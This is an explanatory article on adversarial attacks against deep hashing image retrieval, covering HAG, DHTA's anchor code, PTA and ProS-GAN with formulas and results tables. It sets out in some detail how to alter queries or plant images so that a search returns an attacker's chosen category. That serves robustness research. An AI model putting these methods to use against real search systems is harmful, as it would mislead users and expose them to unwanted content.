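# Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks on Deep Hashing Image Retrieval

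## How learned hash search works and how attacks on it are measured

Deep hashing is a way to search large image collections by content. Engineers train a neural network to map images to short binary codes so that similar images get similar codes. To answer a query, the system computes the query image's code and returns the stored images whose codes differ from it in the fewest bits. A 64-bit code takes up eight bytes, and a computer can compare two codes almost instantly, so the technique is practical for collections of millions of images. Its uses include product search from a photograph and face recognition.

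The networks behind learned hash search share a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers. Altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a network produce a badly wrong output. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In hash search the output is a code, and a wrong code brings back the wrong images. An untargeted attack only makes the search return irrelevant images, while a targeted attack makes it return images of a category that the attacker chose. *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who searches with a doctored cartoon and gets violent images back. Many attacks compute a separate change for each image, but a universal perturbation is one fixed change that works on most of the images an attacker adds it to.

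### From image to ranked list

The network f takes the pixels of an image x and outputs K real numbers, where K is the code length, usually 12 to 64 in published experiments. The sign function turns each positive number into the bit +1 and each negative number into the bit −1, so the hash code is h = sign(f(x)). The Hamming distance d between two codes h and h′ is the number of bits in which they differ.

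With bits of +1 and −1, the same distance comes out of an inner product. Multiply the two codes bit by bit and add up the results: each agreeing bit contributes +1 and each differing bit −1, which gives (K − d) − d, or K − 2d. Rearranged, this is

d = (K − h·h′) / 2

The identity is useful to an attacker because an inner product is also defined for real numbers between −1 and +1, whereas a count of differing bits is not.

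In this example, a query photograph of a dog has the 8-bit code + + − + − − + −, and the database contains four images.

| Stored image | Code | h·h′ | d | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog | + + − + − − + + | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B: dog beside a truck | + − − + − + + − | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C: cat | − + + + − − − + | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| D: truck | − − + − + + − − | −6 | 7 | 4 |

The search returns A, B, C, D in that order. It never consults a label. Whatever changes the query's code changes the list.

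### How the victim models learn their codes

Three training methods, DPSH, HashNet and CSQ, supply many of the victim models in this literature.

*Feature Learning based Deep Supervised Hashing with Pairwise Labels* (Li, Wang and Kang, 2015) introduces deep pairwise-supervised hashing (DPSH), which learns from pairs of images labelled similar or dissimilar. The model treats σ(½ u·u′) as the probability that a pair is similar, where u and u′ are the network's real-valued outputs for the two images and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training maximises the probability of the given labels. A second term penalises the gap between u and its binary code, so that the sign function loses little information when it converts u to bits.

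*HashNet* (Cao, Long and colleagues, 2017) also learns from pairs. It gives extra weight to similar pairs, which are usually far rarer than dissimilar ones, and brings the rounding into training. Training starts with the smooth curve tanh(βz) in place of the sign function and raises β in stages, which makes the curve steeper until it is practically a step.

CSQ, or central similarity quantization, drops the pairs. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Central Similarity Quantization for Efficient Image and Video Retrieval*, fix a hash centre for every class before training begins and then pull the code of each image towards the centre of its class. They take the centres, where they can, from the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two rows have inner product zero. By the identity above, such rows differ in exactly K/2 bits. An image with several labels gets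 a centre by majority vote, bit by bit, over the centres of its classes, with ties settled at random. (Bai and colleagues later used the same kind of vote, over sample images of a category, to compute an attacker's target code, the anchor code.)

Unrelated classes also generally differ in about half their bits, provided that each class has compact codes. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (2023) models the distance between classes as a binomial variable. With 64 bits and many classes, its mean is 32, and 99.7% of distances fall between 20 and 44. A targeted attack on such a model therefore has to flip about 32 specific bits and leave the rest unchanged.

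### Why attacks on classifiers do not carry over

A classifier chooses from a closed list of labels, and its training loss J(x, y) measures how badly its output for image x fits label y. An attacker who can compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels knows in which direction to nudge each of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

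x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The attack changes every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Hashing experiments often set it to 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Such small changes are enough because there are so many of them. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, they shift the output by εmn, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted version, in which the attacker puts the desired label into the loss and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

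Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step at a smaller size η and recomputes the gradient each time:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + η · sign(∇J(x(t), y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the limit. FGSM is the one-step case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from many random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

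Neither formula applies directly to a hashing model. The model outputs a code and has no label to put into J, so a targeted attacker must first find a code that represents the chosen category. Much of the work on targeted attacks is about how to find a good one. The sign function is also an obstacle because it is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero for practically every input, and the attacker can't use it to decide which way to change a pixel.

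The usual remedy borrows HashNet's smooth curve. With a target code g in hand, the attacker solves

minimise −(1/K) · g·tanh(β f(x′)), with every pixel of x′ within ε of x

Once the tanh values are close to +1 or −1, the expression approximately equals 2d/K − 1, where d is the distance between the image's code and the target code, so lowering it brings the code closer to the target. The factor β is needed because tanh also has nearly flat stretches. At a network output of 3, the slope is about 0.01 with β = 1 and about 0.09 with β = 0.1. Bai and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 steps at β = 0.1, then raised β to 1 over another 1,000.

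### HAG, the first attack on deep hashing

That schedule came from an earlier attack, hash adversary generation or HAG, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search*, presented as a way to test how robust hashing models are. HAG is untargeted, and this spares it the search for a target code: the image's own original code h will do, with the direction reversed. The attack looks for a small change that makes the new code as unlike h as possible. In the notation above,

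minimise (1/K) · h·tanh(β f(x′)), with x′ close to x

If the attack succeeds completely, every bit flips and the new code is −h. A stored image that was d bits away is now K − d bits away, so the ranking reverses. In the example, dogs A and B move from distances 1 and 2 to distances 7 and 6, while the truck moves from 7 to 1. The truck now ranks first only because its code was nearly the opposite of the query's original code; the attacker didn't choose it. HAG's task is easier than a targeted attacker's because any flipped bit counts as progress.

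### What the attacker can see and what the attacker alters

All of these formulas need the gradient of f. An attacker with white-box access can compute it because they know the victim model's architecture and parameters. An attacker with grey-box access knows the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker with black-box access knows neither and can at most submit images and see the results. Attackers who can't compute the gradient commonly build the attack on a surrogate model and hope it transfers, meaning that the altered image also works on the victim model. Yang and colleagues tested whether HAG's changes transfer, and built a black-box version by combining different kinds of perturbations.

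Transfer is harder to take for granted between hashing models than between classifiers. Classifiers trained on the same data share a list of labels, but hashing models may not agree on what each bit means, so matching a particular code on the surrogate is no use in itself. For the attack to transfer, the change has to move the image towards the target category in both models.

Attacks also differ in what they alter. Most published ones alter the query, which suits an attacker who controls what the user searches with. An attacker can use the same arithmetic to plant an altered image in the database, because the distance between a query and a stored image is the same in both directions. For example, a seller could upload a product photograph whose code lies near the codes of popular searches. This attack succeeds if the planted image ranks high for other people's queries, which the standard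 scores for altered queries do not measure. Poisoning attacks act during training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, add a few altered images to the training data so that chosen, unaltered queries return the attacker's category. Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *DarkHash*, fine-tune a finished model to add a hidden trigger.

### MAP, t-MAP and the clean baseline

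The standard score for a search is mean average precision (MAP). For each relevant image in a query's ranked list, precision is the share of images up to and including that rank that are relevant. The query's average precision is the mean of these shares, and MAP is the mean of average precision over many queries. In the example, the relevant images for the dog are A and B, at ranks 1 and 2, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2)/2 = 1.

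An untargeted attack tries to lower MAP. HAG does this by pushing an image's hash code away from its original code. In *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran HAG on NUS-WIDE, a large collection of web photographs, and it lowered MAP from 74.99% to 14.55% with 16-bit codes. Their own attack, which pushes the code away from those of all related images and towards those of unrelated ones, lowered MAP to 11.81%. HAG's simpler method therefore achieved nearly all of the same reduction.

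For targeted attacks, Bai and colleagues defined t-MAP, which is MAP with the attacker's target category counted as relevant. A targeted attack tries to raise t-MAP. Suppose the target is "truck" and the attack flips the first six bits of the query's code, giving − − + − + + + −. The distances to A, B, C and D are now 7, 4, 6 and 1, so the ranking becomes D, B, C, A. If each image has a single label and B's is "dog", D is the only truck. It moves from rank 4 to rank 1, which raises the target score from 1/4 to 1.

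Now suppose B carries both of its labels. Before any attack, the trucks are at ranks 2 and 4, so the target score is (1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.5. The same attack moves them to ranks 1 and 2. The final score is again 1, but the attack accounts for only 0.5 of it.

The t-MAP of clean queries varies widely between real datasets. On ImageNet, where each image has one label, Bai and colleagues measured 1.4% to 3.8%. NUS-WIDE images often have several labels, and a result counts as relevant if it shares even one with the target. On that dataset, Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured 55.5% to 55.9% in *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing*, which introduced the ProS-GAN attack. Random noise of the same size as an attack left the score unchanged.

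The baseline also varies between studies that use the same dataset. *HUANG* (Huang and Shen, 2025) and *DiffHash* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) report clean scores on NUS-WIDE well below 55%.

| Study | Victim model | Clean t-MAP on NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (ProS-GAN) | DPSH | 55.5–55.9% |
| Wang and colleagues (ProS-GAN) | HashNet | 54.4–55.4% |
| Huang and Shen | DPSH | 46.3–47.6% |
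| Huang and Shen | HashNet | 30.5–37.8% |
| Huang and Shen | CSQ | 38.1–41.5% |
| Bai and colleagues | VGG-11 network with a hashing layer | 36.0–38.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | CSQ | 25.5–27.4% |

Part of the spread probably comes from the scoring. The ProS-GAN paper ranks the whole database, while Bai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues count only the first 5,000 results. The network, queries and target labels chosen also affect the scores. A t-MAP of 60% could indicate a weak attack in one set-up and a strong one in another, so an attack's strength can be judged only by its gain over the clean score from the same experiment.

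Raw scores can put results in the wrong order. With 64-bit codes, the attack of Bai and colleagues gained 80 points on ImageNet and 50 on NUS-WIDE, even though its raw score was lower on ImageNet (82.1%) than on NUS-WIDE (88.8%).

The ProS-GAN paper also reports how much repeated gradient steps improve an attack, using 32-bit codes on NUS-WIDE, where the clean score was 55.7%. A single FGSM step towards the anchor code scored 66.8%, and 100 smaller steps scored 77.3%. The original 2,000-step procedure scored slightly less, 75.7%, but changed the image much more faintly. Searching directly with the paper's own target code, with no image involved, scored 81.3%, so an attack could gain only about 26 points over the clean score, of which the single step gained 11 and the 100 steps nearly 22.

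## DHTA, a gradient attack that steers a query to a chosen category

To make a search return trucks, an attacker needs a target hash code for trucks. The simplest way to get one is to pick a random image of a truck and compute its code. The attacker then alters the query until its code matches the target. This is called a point-to-point attack.

The idea comes from *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019), which proposed a way to search with a private photograph without uploading it. The method alters a harmless picture, such as a flower, until a network gives it almost the same descriptor as the private photograph. A descriptor is a list of real numbers that some search systems use in place of a binary code. The user wants exactly the results that the private photograph would bring up, so there is only one image to match. An attacker who wants a category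 has many images to choose from, and some are bad choices.

In the previous section's example database, the two images with trucks are B, which shows a dog beside a truck, and D. If the attacker copies B's code, the distances to A, B, C and D become 3, 0, 6 and 5, so A, which shows a dog, ranks second, ahead of D.

### The anchor code

Bai and colleagues replaced the single image with a set. In their deep hashing targeted attack, DHTA, the attacker collects n images of the target category, computes their codes h₁ to hₙ, and looks for the code h with the smallest average distance to all of them:

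minimise (1/n) · [ d(h, h₁) + … + d(h, hₙ) ]

The solution is the anchor code. Each of its bits is the majority vote of the sample codes at that position, with ties going to +1. Here is the vote for three images with 4-bit codes.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | + | + | − | + |
| Code 2 | + | − | − | + |
| Code 3 | − | + | − | + |
| Anchor code | + | + | − | + |

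The anchor code is 0, 1 and 1 bits away from the three codes, a total of 2. Copying code 2 gives distances of 1, 0 and 2, a total of 3, and copying code 3 gives the same total. A point-to-point attacker would therefore do worse than the vote with two of the three codes. Here the anchor code equals code 1, but it need not match any sample. For example, the codes (−,+,+), (+,−,+) and (+,+,−) have the anchor code (+,+,+), with a total distance of 3, while copying any one of them gives a total of 4.

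No code has a smaller total distance to the samples' codes than the one chosen by majority vote, because the attacker can choose each bit separately. The total distance is the number of disagreements, which the attacker can add up position by position. If p of the samples have +1 at some position and m have −1, choosing +1 there adds m disagreements and choosing −1 adds p, whatever the other bits are. The majority bit therefore adds the fewest disagreements at every position. For a 64-bit code, the attacker takes 64 votes instead of searching about 18 billion billion possible codes.

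This guarantee covers only average distance. The anchor code may not give the best ranking, and a small change to the query may not be enough to produce that code.

### Why the attack starts smooth and ends sharp

To alter the query, DHTA minimises −(1/K) · hₐ·tanh(α f(x′)), which is the objective from the previous section with the anchor code hₐ as the target code and α in place of β. A small α keeps the gradient usable for bits whose network output is far from zero. But with α = 0.1, the tanh curve is almost straight for outputs of a few units, so the attack can gain as much by enlarging an output that already has the right sign as by flipping a wrong one. Suppose the target code has +1 at two positions, where the network's outputs are 3 and −0.3. Raising the first output to 4 increases its tanh value by 0.09. Raising the second to +0.3 increases its tanh value by only 0.06, even though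 the first change leaves the hash code the same and the second corrects a bit. With α = 1, the increases are less than 0.01 for the first output and 0.58 for the second.

The first 1,000 steps use α = 0.1, so they can still move bits that are far on the wrong side. Over the next 1,000 steps, α rises through 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, with 200 steps at each value, which increasingly concentrates the updates on bits that are close to flipping.

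Shorter runs suggest that the sharpening matters more than the extra steps. On ImageNet with 32-bit codes, t-MAP was 66.3% after 100 steps and had nearly levelled off by 500 steps (68.3%) and 1,000 steps (68.4%). It then rose to 74.1% after 1,500 steps and 77.8% after 2,000, while α was increasing. An attacker short of time can still do well without this second phase, since 100 steps achieved between 82% and 88% of the full gain over the clean score across the four code lengths.

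### Results on ImageNet and NUS-WIDE

For the main tests, Bai and colleagues attacked a hashing model based on VGG-11, a standard image network. The ImageNet version covered 100 categories. They drew 100 queries at random from each dataset, gave each query a random target label and computed the anchor codes from nine images. They limited the perturbation to 0.032, or about 8/255. They scored the first 1,000 results on ImageNet and the first 5,000 on NUS-WIDE. The last column of the table gives the model's MAP for unaltered queries.

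| Dataset | Bits | Clean t-MAP | Random noise t-MAP | Point-to-point t-MAP | DHTA t-MAP | Clean MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 | 3.8% | 3.3% | 44.4% | 63.7% | 51.0% |
| ImageNet | 32 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 58.3% | 77.8% | 62.7% |
| ImageNet | 48 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 62.5% | 82.3% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet | 64 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 65.6% | 82.1% | 70.1% |
| NUS-WIDE | 16 | 37.6% | 37.3% | 75.5% | 82.4% | 76.9% |
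| NUS-WIDE | 32 | 36.0% | 36.2% | 78.6% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| NUS-WIDE | 48 | 38.3% | 38.3% | 81.4% | 86.8% | 82.1% |
| NUS-WIDE | 64 | 38.7% | 38.6% | 81.3% | 88.8% | 81.6% |

Random noise within the same budget had almost no effect, so the attack works because of the direction of the change, not its size. DHTA beat the point-to-point attack by 16 to 20 points on ImageNet and by 5 to 8 on NUS-WIDE. The lead is probably smaller on NUS-WIDE because its images have multiple labels, so even a poorly chosen image retrieves many results that count as correct. With only 100 queries per dataset, small differences such as the one between 48 and 64 bits on ImageNet mean little.

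Bai and colleagues also tried an attack from image classification that copies one target image's features from just before the hashing layer. On ImageNet with 48 bits, it scored 34.2%. Copying one image's hash code instead scored 62.5%, and aiming at the anchor code scored 82.3%. Most of the improvement came from targeting the hash code instead of the features, and the vote that produces the anchor code added about 20 points.

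The changes were faint, with a root-mean-square change per pixel value on ImageNet of 0.0084 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about two of the 255 brightness steps. With 32 bits, t-MAP rose from 25.4% at a budget of 0.01 to 61.3% at 0.02 and 75.1% at 0.03, then levelled off at about 79% for 0.04 and 0.05. This suggests that by 0.04 most queries were about as close to the anchor code as was useful.

DHTA worked against more than one victim model. Against HashNet on NUS-WIDE, it scored 87.0% to 90.5%, compared with 78.1% to 82.7% for the point-to-point attack and 41.9% to 43.6% for clean queries. It also worked on JHMDB, a set of short video clips of human actions. With 64 bits, it scored 66.1% there, compared with 44.4% for the point-to-point attack and 6.9% for clean queries.

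### Why an altered query can outscore a genuine one

At 48 bits on ImageNet, DHTA's t-MAP was 82.3%, while the model's clean MAP was 67.8%. On average, queries with altered images from other categories retrieved the target category more accurately than queries with unaltered images retrieved their own. This is because the attack aims for the middle of the target category's hash codes, and an unaltered image's code is rarely there.

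Suppose 90% of a category's codes have the same bit at each position. The anchor code has that majority bit, so it disagrees with a random member 10% of the time. Two random members disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), since either one may have the minority bit. With 48 bits, the anchor code is on average 4.8 bits from the members, while the members are 8.6 bits from one another. The whole category is therefore more likely to rank ahead of everything else if the attacker steers the query toward the anchor code rather than toward one member's code.

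The point-to-point scores fit this account. An attacker who copies a real image's code should do about as well as a genuine query from the target category, less any loss from not matching that code exactly. On NUS-WIDE the point-to-point attack came within two points of the clean MAP at every code length, and on ImageNet it fell 4 to 7 points short. In the ProS-GAN paper, Wang and colleagues tested the account more directly by searching with the anchor code itself, without any image. The anchor code scored higher than the clean MAP on all three datasets and at all four code lengths. On NUS-WIDE with 32 bits, for example, it scored 78.4% against 71.3%.

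The attack can therefore work well even when the model's results for ordinary queries are mediocre, as long as each category's codes have a clear centre.

### How many samples the vote needs

The vote needs very few images. Bai and colleagues tried every odd number of samples from 1 to 13. One sample gives the point-to-point attack, which did much worse. With three or more, t-MAP exceeded the clean MAP at every code length they tested, and it kept rising as they added samples. This makes the attack easy to prepare, because an attacker can collect a few pictures of almost anything.

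The 90% example shows why a few samples are enough. A single copied 48-bit code differs from the category's majority in 4.8 bits on average. If errors are independent across samples, voting reduces this to 1.3 bits with three samples and about 0.04 with nine. Real errors are less independent, since an outlier tends to differ in many bits at once, but it still counts as only one vote at each position.

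### Categories the model never learned

An attacker who downloads a hashing model may not know which categories its makers trained it on. To simulate this case, Bai and colleagues used ten other ImageNet categories, absent from training, as targets. The model computed codes for the new images as usual, and the attack proceeded as before.

With nine samples, t-MAP ranged from 37.3% at 16 bits to 55.1% at 48 bits, which is 24 to 30 points below the scores for familiar categories. Larger samples helped, raising t-MAP at 48 bits from 48.9% with five images to 56.9% with eleven. The attack works on unfamiliar categories because the network's features are general enough to give images of the same category somewhat similar codes. But training did not pull these codes together, so they are probably more scattered, in which case even a query that matched the anchor code exactly would retrieve many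 images from other categories. The lower scores may reflect this scatter more than any difficulty in altering the query.

### What DHTA requires and what it ignores

DHTA needs white-box access, and Wang and colleagues found that its altered images had almost no effect on models built from a different network. The attacker also has to run the attack again for every query.

Reported running times for the 2,000-step attack vary. In the ProS-GAN paper, Wang and colleagues timed it at 5.6 to 10 seconds per image. The 2023 evaluation by Wang and colleagues, which used a smaller network and a newer graphics card, put it at about 0.6 seconds. They also cut the attack to 20 PGD steps, which took about 0.01 seconds. On NUS-WIDE with 32 bits, this version lowered MAP to 26.9%, nearly as far as the full attack's 26.0%. The extra steps mainly make the change to the image fainter. The ProS-GAN paper's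 100-step version matched the full attack's t-MAP in 0.28 seconds, but it changed pixel values by a root-mean-square average of 0.026, compared with 0.008 for the full attack.

A more basic weakness is that the vote uses only codes from the target category. Suppose the database in the 4-bit example also contains an image from another category with the code (+,+,+,+). This image is 1 bit from the anchor code, so it ties with codes 2 and 3, which belong to two of the three images the attacker wants. The code (−,−,−,+) is 2, 1 and 1 bits from the three target images, a total of 4, which is twice the anchor code's total. But the unwanted image is 3 bits away, so all three targets rank ahead of it, which is a better result for the attacker despite the larger average distance.

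One answer is to keep a target code but take the other categories into account when choosing it, as ProS-GAN does with its prototype code. (For untargeted attacks, the pharos code of the 2023 evaluation similarly accounts for unrelated images.) Another is to drop the target code and attack the ranking directly.

### PTA, which works on the ranking

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Target-Oriented Attack against Deep Hashing-based Retrieval*, took the second route. Their attack, PTA, alters the query so as to raise the average precision that goes into t-MAP, so it works directly on something close to its own score. In terms of ranks, with P as the set of images from the target category, average precision is

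AP = (1/|P|) · Σ (rank of i within P) / (rank of i among all images), summed over every image i in P

An image's rank is one plus the number of images that are more similar to the query. The system computes it by comparing pairs of images and recording a 1 or a 0 for each comparison. The count changes only when two images swap places, and everywhere else its gradient is zero, so the attacker faces the same obstacle as with the sign function.

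Brown, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth-AP*, had dealt with this problem in training search networks. They replaced each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth curve,

G(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/τ))

where x is the difference in similarity between the two images. This is the tanh curve again, shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the temperature τ does the opposite job to α. A small τ gives a close approximation to the true ranking, but only pairs that are nearly tied then have a useful gradient. A large τ gives more pairs an influence and makes the approximation looser. PTA relaxes the comparisons in this general way. It also computes average precision over a small subset of the database, which keeps the number of comparisons manageable.

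An objective of this kind rewards different changes from DHTA's. Brown and colleagues point out that a distance-based loss gives equal credit for reducing the gap between two wrongly ordered images from 0.8 to 0.5 and from 0.2 to −0.1, although only the second change reverses their order. Average precision also gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list. In the 4-bit example, with a tie counted as half a place, the anchor code has an average precision of 0.89 and (−,−,−,+) has 1, so the code that scores worse under DHTA's objective would score better under PTA's. *A Smart Adversarial Attack on Deep Hashing Based Image Retrieval* (2021) had already weighted images according to average precision, but still optimized a substitute for Hamming distance.

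PTA also addresses a problem with how researchers choose targets for their experiments. On datasets with several labels per image, they usually take the target labels from a random image. If that image shows a person, a beach and the sky, any result with one of the three counts as a success. Targeting only beaches is harder, and Zhao and colleagues found that earlier attacks did poorly at it. PTA outperformed those attacks on both single-label and multi-label targets.

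Liu and colleagues describe PTA as the only gradient attack that relies on neither representative codes nor labels. PTA does not use representative codes, but the claim about labels needs qualifying, because the attacker can't compute average precision without knowing which images in the subset belong to the target category. In Liu and colleagues' tests against CSQ, PTA scored 28 to 36 points higher than DHTA on NUS-WIDE. On FLICKR-25K, a set of 25,000 Flickr photographs, the two scored within four points of each other, and DHTA was ahead at 16 bits.

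## ProS-GAN, a generator that produces the attack in one pass

DHTA starts from scratch with every query, and its vote counts only images from the target category. In the ProS-GAN paper, Wang and colleagues address both problems by training neural networks in advance. One network learns a target code for each category from images inside and outside it. Another learns to alter any image so that its hash code lands near that target code. After training, the attacker supplies an image and a label and gets the altered image in about five milliseconds.

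ProS-GAN, short for prototype-supervised adversarial network, is a kind of generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator produces images, its discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the two train against each other.

### One image and one label, step by step

Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a dog to retrieve images of trucks. The target label is a list of numbers, one per category, with a 1 for "truck" and 0 for everything else. The first network, PrototypeNet, passes this list through layers of 4,096 and 512 units to produce a semantic representation, a list of numbers that describes the category. It uses this representation to compute the prototype code, which is the target hash code for trucks, and to reconstruct the label.

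The generator works from the semantic representation, not the prototype code. It enlarges the representation to the size of the photograph, stacks the two, then compresses the stack and rebuilds it into a new image. Near the end, it brings in the original photograph again so that it doesn't have to redraw the dog from compressed information. The output should still look like the dog but have a hash code close to the trucks' codes.

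The discriminator takes an image and gives one output per category, plus a final output for "fake". For three categories, the training goals are as follows:

| Image and goal | Dog | Cat | Truck | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dog, discriminator's goal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered dog, discriminator's goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Altered dog, generator's goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator and discriminator compete only over the discriminator's last output. They cooperate on the category, since both training objectives are met when the discriminator labels the altered dog a truck. After training, the attacker needs only PrototypeNet and the generator.

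### The prototype code

PrototypeNet learns from the hash codes that the victim model gives to the training images. For one target label, let u be PrototypeNet's real-valued output before rounding, and let bⱼ be the code of training image j. Let sⱼ be 1 if the image shares a category with the target label and 0 if not. The pairwise loss is

Σⱼ [ log(1 + e^(Ωⱼ)) − sⱼΩⱼ ], where Ωⱼ = ½ u·bⱼ

This is DPSH's loss with a label in place of one of the two images. For a relevant image, the term is small when u agrees with the image's code. For an irrelevant image, it is small when they disagree. A gradient step moves u in the direction

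Σⱼ (sⱼ − σ(Ωⱼ)) bⱼ

Relevant images therefore pull u towards their codes, and irrelevant images push it away from theirs. The effect is strongest when a relevant image's code is far from u or an irrelevant image's code is close to it. DHTA's vote gives every sample from the target category equal weight and uses no irrelevant images.

The 4-bit example from the previous section shows the difference. The anchor code (+,+,−,+) was close to the three target images but only 1 bit from an unwanted image with the code (+,+,+,+). Its pairwise loss is 0.75 for the three targets and 1.31 for the unwanted image, 2.07 in total. The code (−,−,−,+) has a higher loss for the targets, 1.32, but only 0.31 for the unwanted image. Its total of 1.63 is the lowest of all 16 possible codes, and it also ranked all three targets first.

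PrototypeNet's training loss has two other terms. One, with a weight of 0.0001, keeps u close to its rounded code. The other, with a weight of 1, compares the reconstructed label with the real one so that the semantic representation keeps the category information. HUANG, the diffusion attack by Huang and Shen, uses PrototypeNet's pairwise term for its own prototype code.

However, separating categories does not require a neural network. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that a weighted vote gives the best code for a similar objective if each irrelevant image is counted as a vote against its own bits. In the 4-bit example, this vote also gives (−,−,−,+) if the tie at the fourth bit goes to +1. The improvement over the anchor code comes from counting the other categories.

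### What the generator's loss trades off

With g as the prototype code, y as the target label and D as the discriminator, the generator minimises

J_code + λ·J_size + μ·J_disc

where

- J_code = 1 − (1/K) · g·f(x′)
- J_size = ‖x − x′‖²
- J_disc = ‖D(x′) − (y, 0)‖²

J_code is approximately 2d/K, where d is the number of bits in which the altered image's hash code differs from the prototype code. J_size penalises changes to the pixels. J_disc is lowest when the discriminator assigns the image to the target category and classifies it as real.

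The weight λ controls the balance between attack strength and how visible the changes to the image are. Wang and colleagues set it to 50 for NUS-WIDE and MS-COCO and to 100 for FLICKR-25K. When they raised it on NUS-WIDE, the changes became fainter and t-MAP fell. They set μ to 1; a larger value would put more weight on realism and a recognisable category, and less on a close match to the prototype code.

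This loss does not limit how much any one pixel can change, whereas DHTA changes no pixel by more than 8/255. The comparison therefore did not hold the two attacks to the same limit.

### White-box results and where the lead comes from

Wang and colleagues attacked DPSH models built on VGG-11. Besides FLICKR-25K and NUS-WIDE, they used MS-COCO, a set of about 122,000 photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. The table lists the t-MAP scores with 32-bit codes. The last two rows come from searching with the target codes instead of an image.

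| | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries | 63.5% | 55.7% | 42.7% |
| DHTA | 88.4% | 75.7% | 63.2% |
| ProS-GAN | 91.1% | 78.3% | 71.7% |
| Anchor code alone | 88.7% | 78.4% | 64.4% |
| Prototype code alone | 92.9% | 81.3% | 71.9% |

Across code lengths from 12 to 48 bits, ProS-GAN beat DHTA by 2.1 to 2.8 points on FLICKR-25K, 2.6 to 3.7 on NUS-WIDE and 5.7 to 9.4 on MS-COCO. It also led by 2 to 5 points on NUS-WIDE when attacking HashNet and DPH, the hashing model from the HAG experiments.

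Most of this lead comes from the target code. On NUS-WIDE, ProS-GAN's prototype code alone scored 2.9 points higher than DHTA's anchor code, a gap slightly larger than ProS-GAN's lead over DHTA. One pass through the generator came about as close to its target code's score as DHTA's 2,000 gradient steps did, falling 3.1 points short compared with 2.8 for DHTA.

The paper's ablations, which remove parts of the system and measure the drop in performance, provide limited evidence about the prototype code. When Wang and colleagues removed J_code, t-MAP on NUS-WIDE fell sharply, and they concluded that the prototype code determines the attack's performance. But J_code is the only term in the generator's loss that involves the victim model, so almost any attack would fail without it. Training the generator towards the anchor code instead would have been a fairer test. In a second ablation, removing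 the discriminator's category outputs lowered t-MAP at every code length.

### Later runs on the same datasets

ProS-GAN did not always match these results. Yuan and colleagues, who included two of the ProS-GAN authors, ran it against DPH. They also ran THA (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Targeted Attack and Defense for Deep Hashing*), which uses a learned prototype code but alters each image with gradient steps instead of a generator. The t-MAP scores with 32-bit codes were as follows.

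| | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHTA | 83.5% | 70.9% | 53.4% |
| THA | 87.8% | 73.0% | 52.9% |
| ProS-GAN | 66.4% | 74.3% | 33.3% |

On FLICKR-25K the generator caused the poor results, since ProS-GAN's prototype code alone scored about 87%. On MS-COCO the code was poor too, scoring below the anchor code at every length. Yuan and colleagues blame the method's sensitivity to its settings and the difficulty of learning codes for images with many possible labels. That difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since the original experiments reached 71.7% on the same 80 categories.

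In a 2023 evaluation, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how far each attack lowered ordinary MAP. With 32-bit codes, ProS-GAN cut MAP from 76.7% to 34.6% on NUS-WIDE, but only from 81.4% to 76.3% on FLICKR-25K and from 57.9% to 53.7% on MS-COCO. DHTA cut it to 32.6% on FLICKR-25K and 19.2% on MS-COCO. A badly trained generator fails on nearly all images, unlike a gradient attack, which can fail on one image and still succeed on the next.

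### Speed, visibility and the cost of training

ProS-GAN's main advantage is its speed once trained. The ProS-GAN paper gives these figures for 32-bit codes. Visibility is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in units of 0.01.

| Dataset | DHTA, seconds per image | ProS-GAN, seconds per image | DHTA, visibility | ProS-GAN, visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 9.957 | 0.006 | 0.84 | 2.23 |
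| NUS-WIDE | 5.601 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 1.87 |
| MS-COCO | 5.685 | 0.005 | 0.63 | 1.86 |

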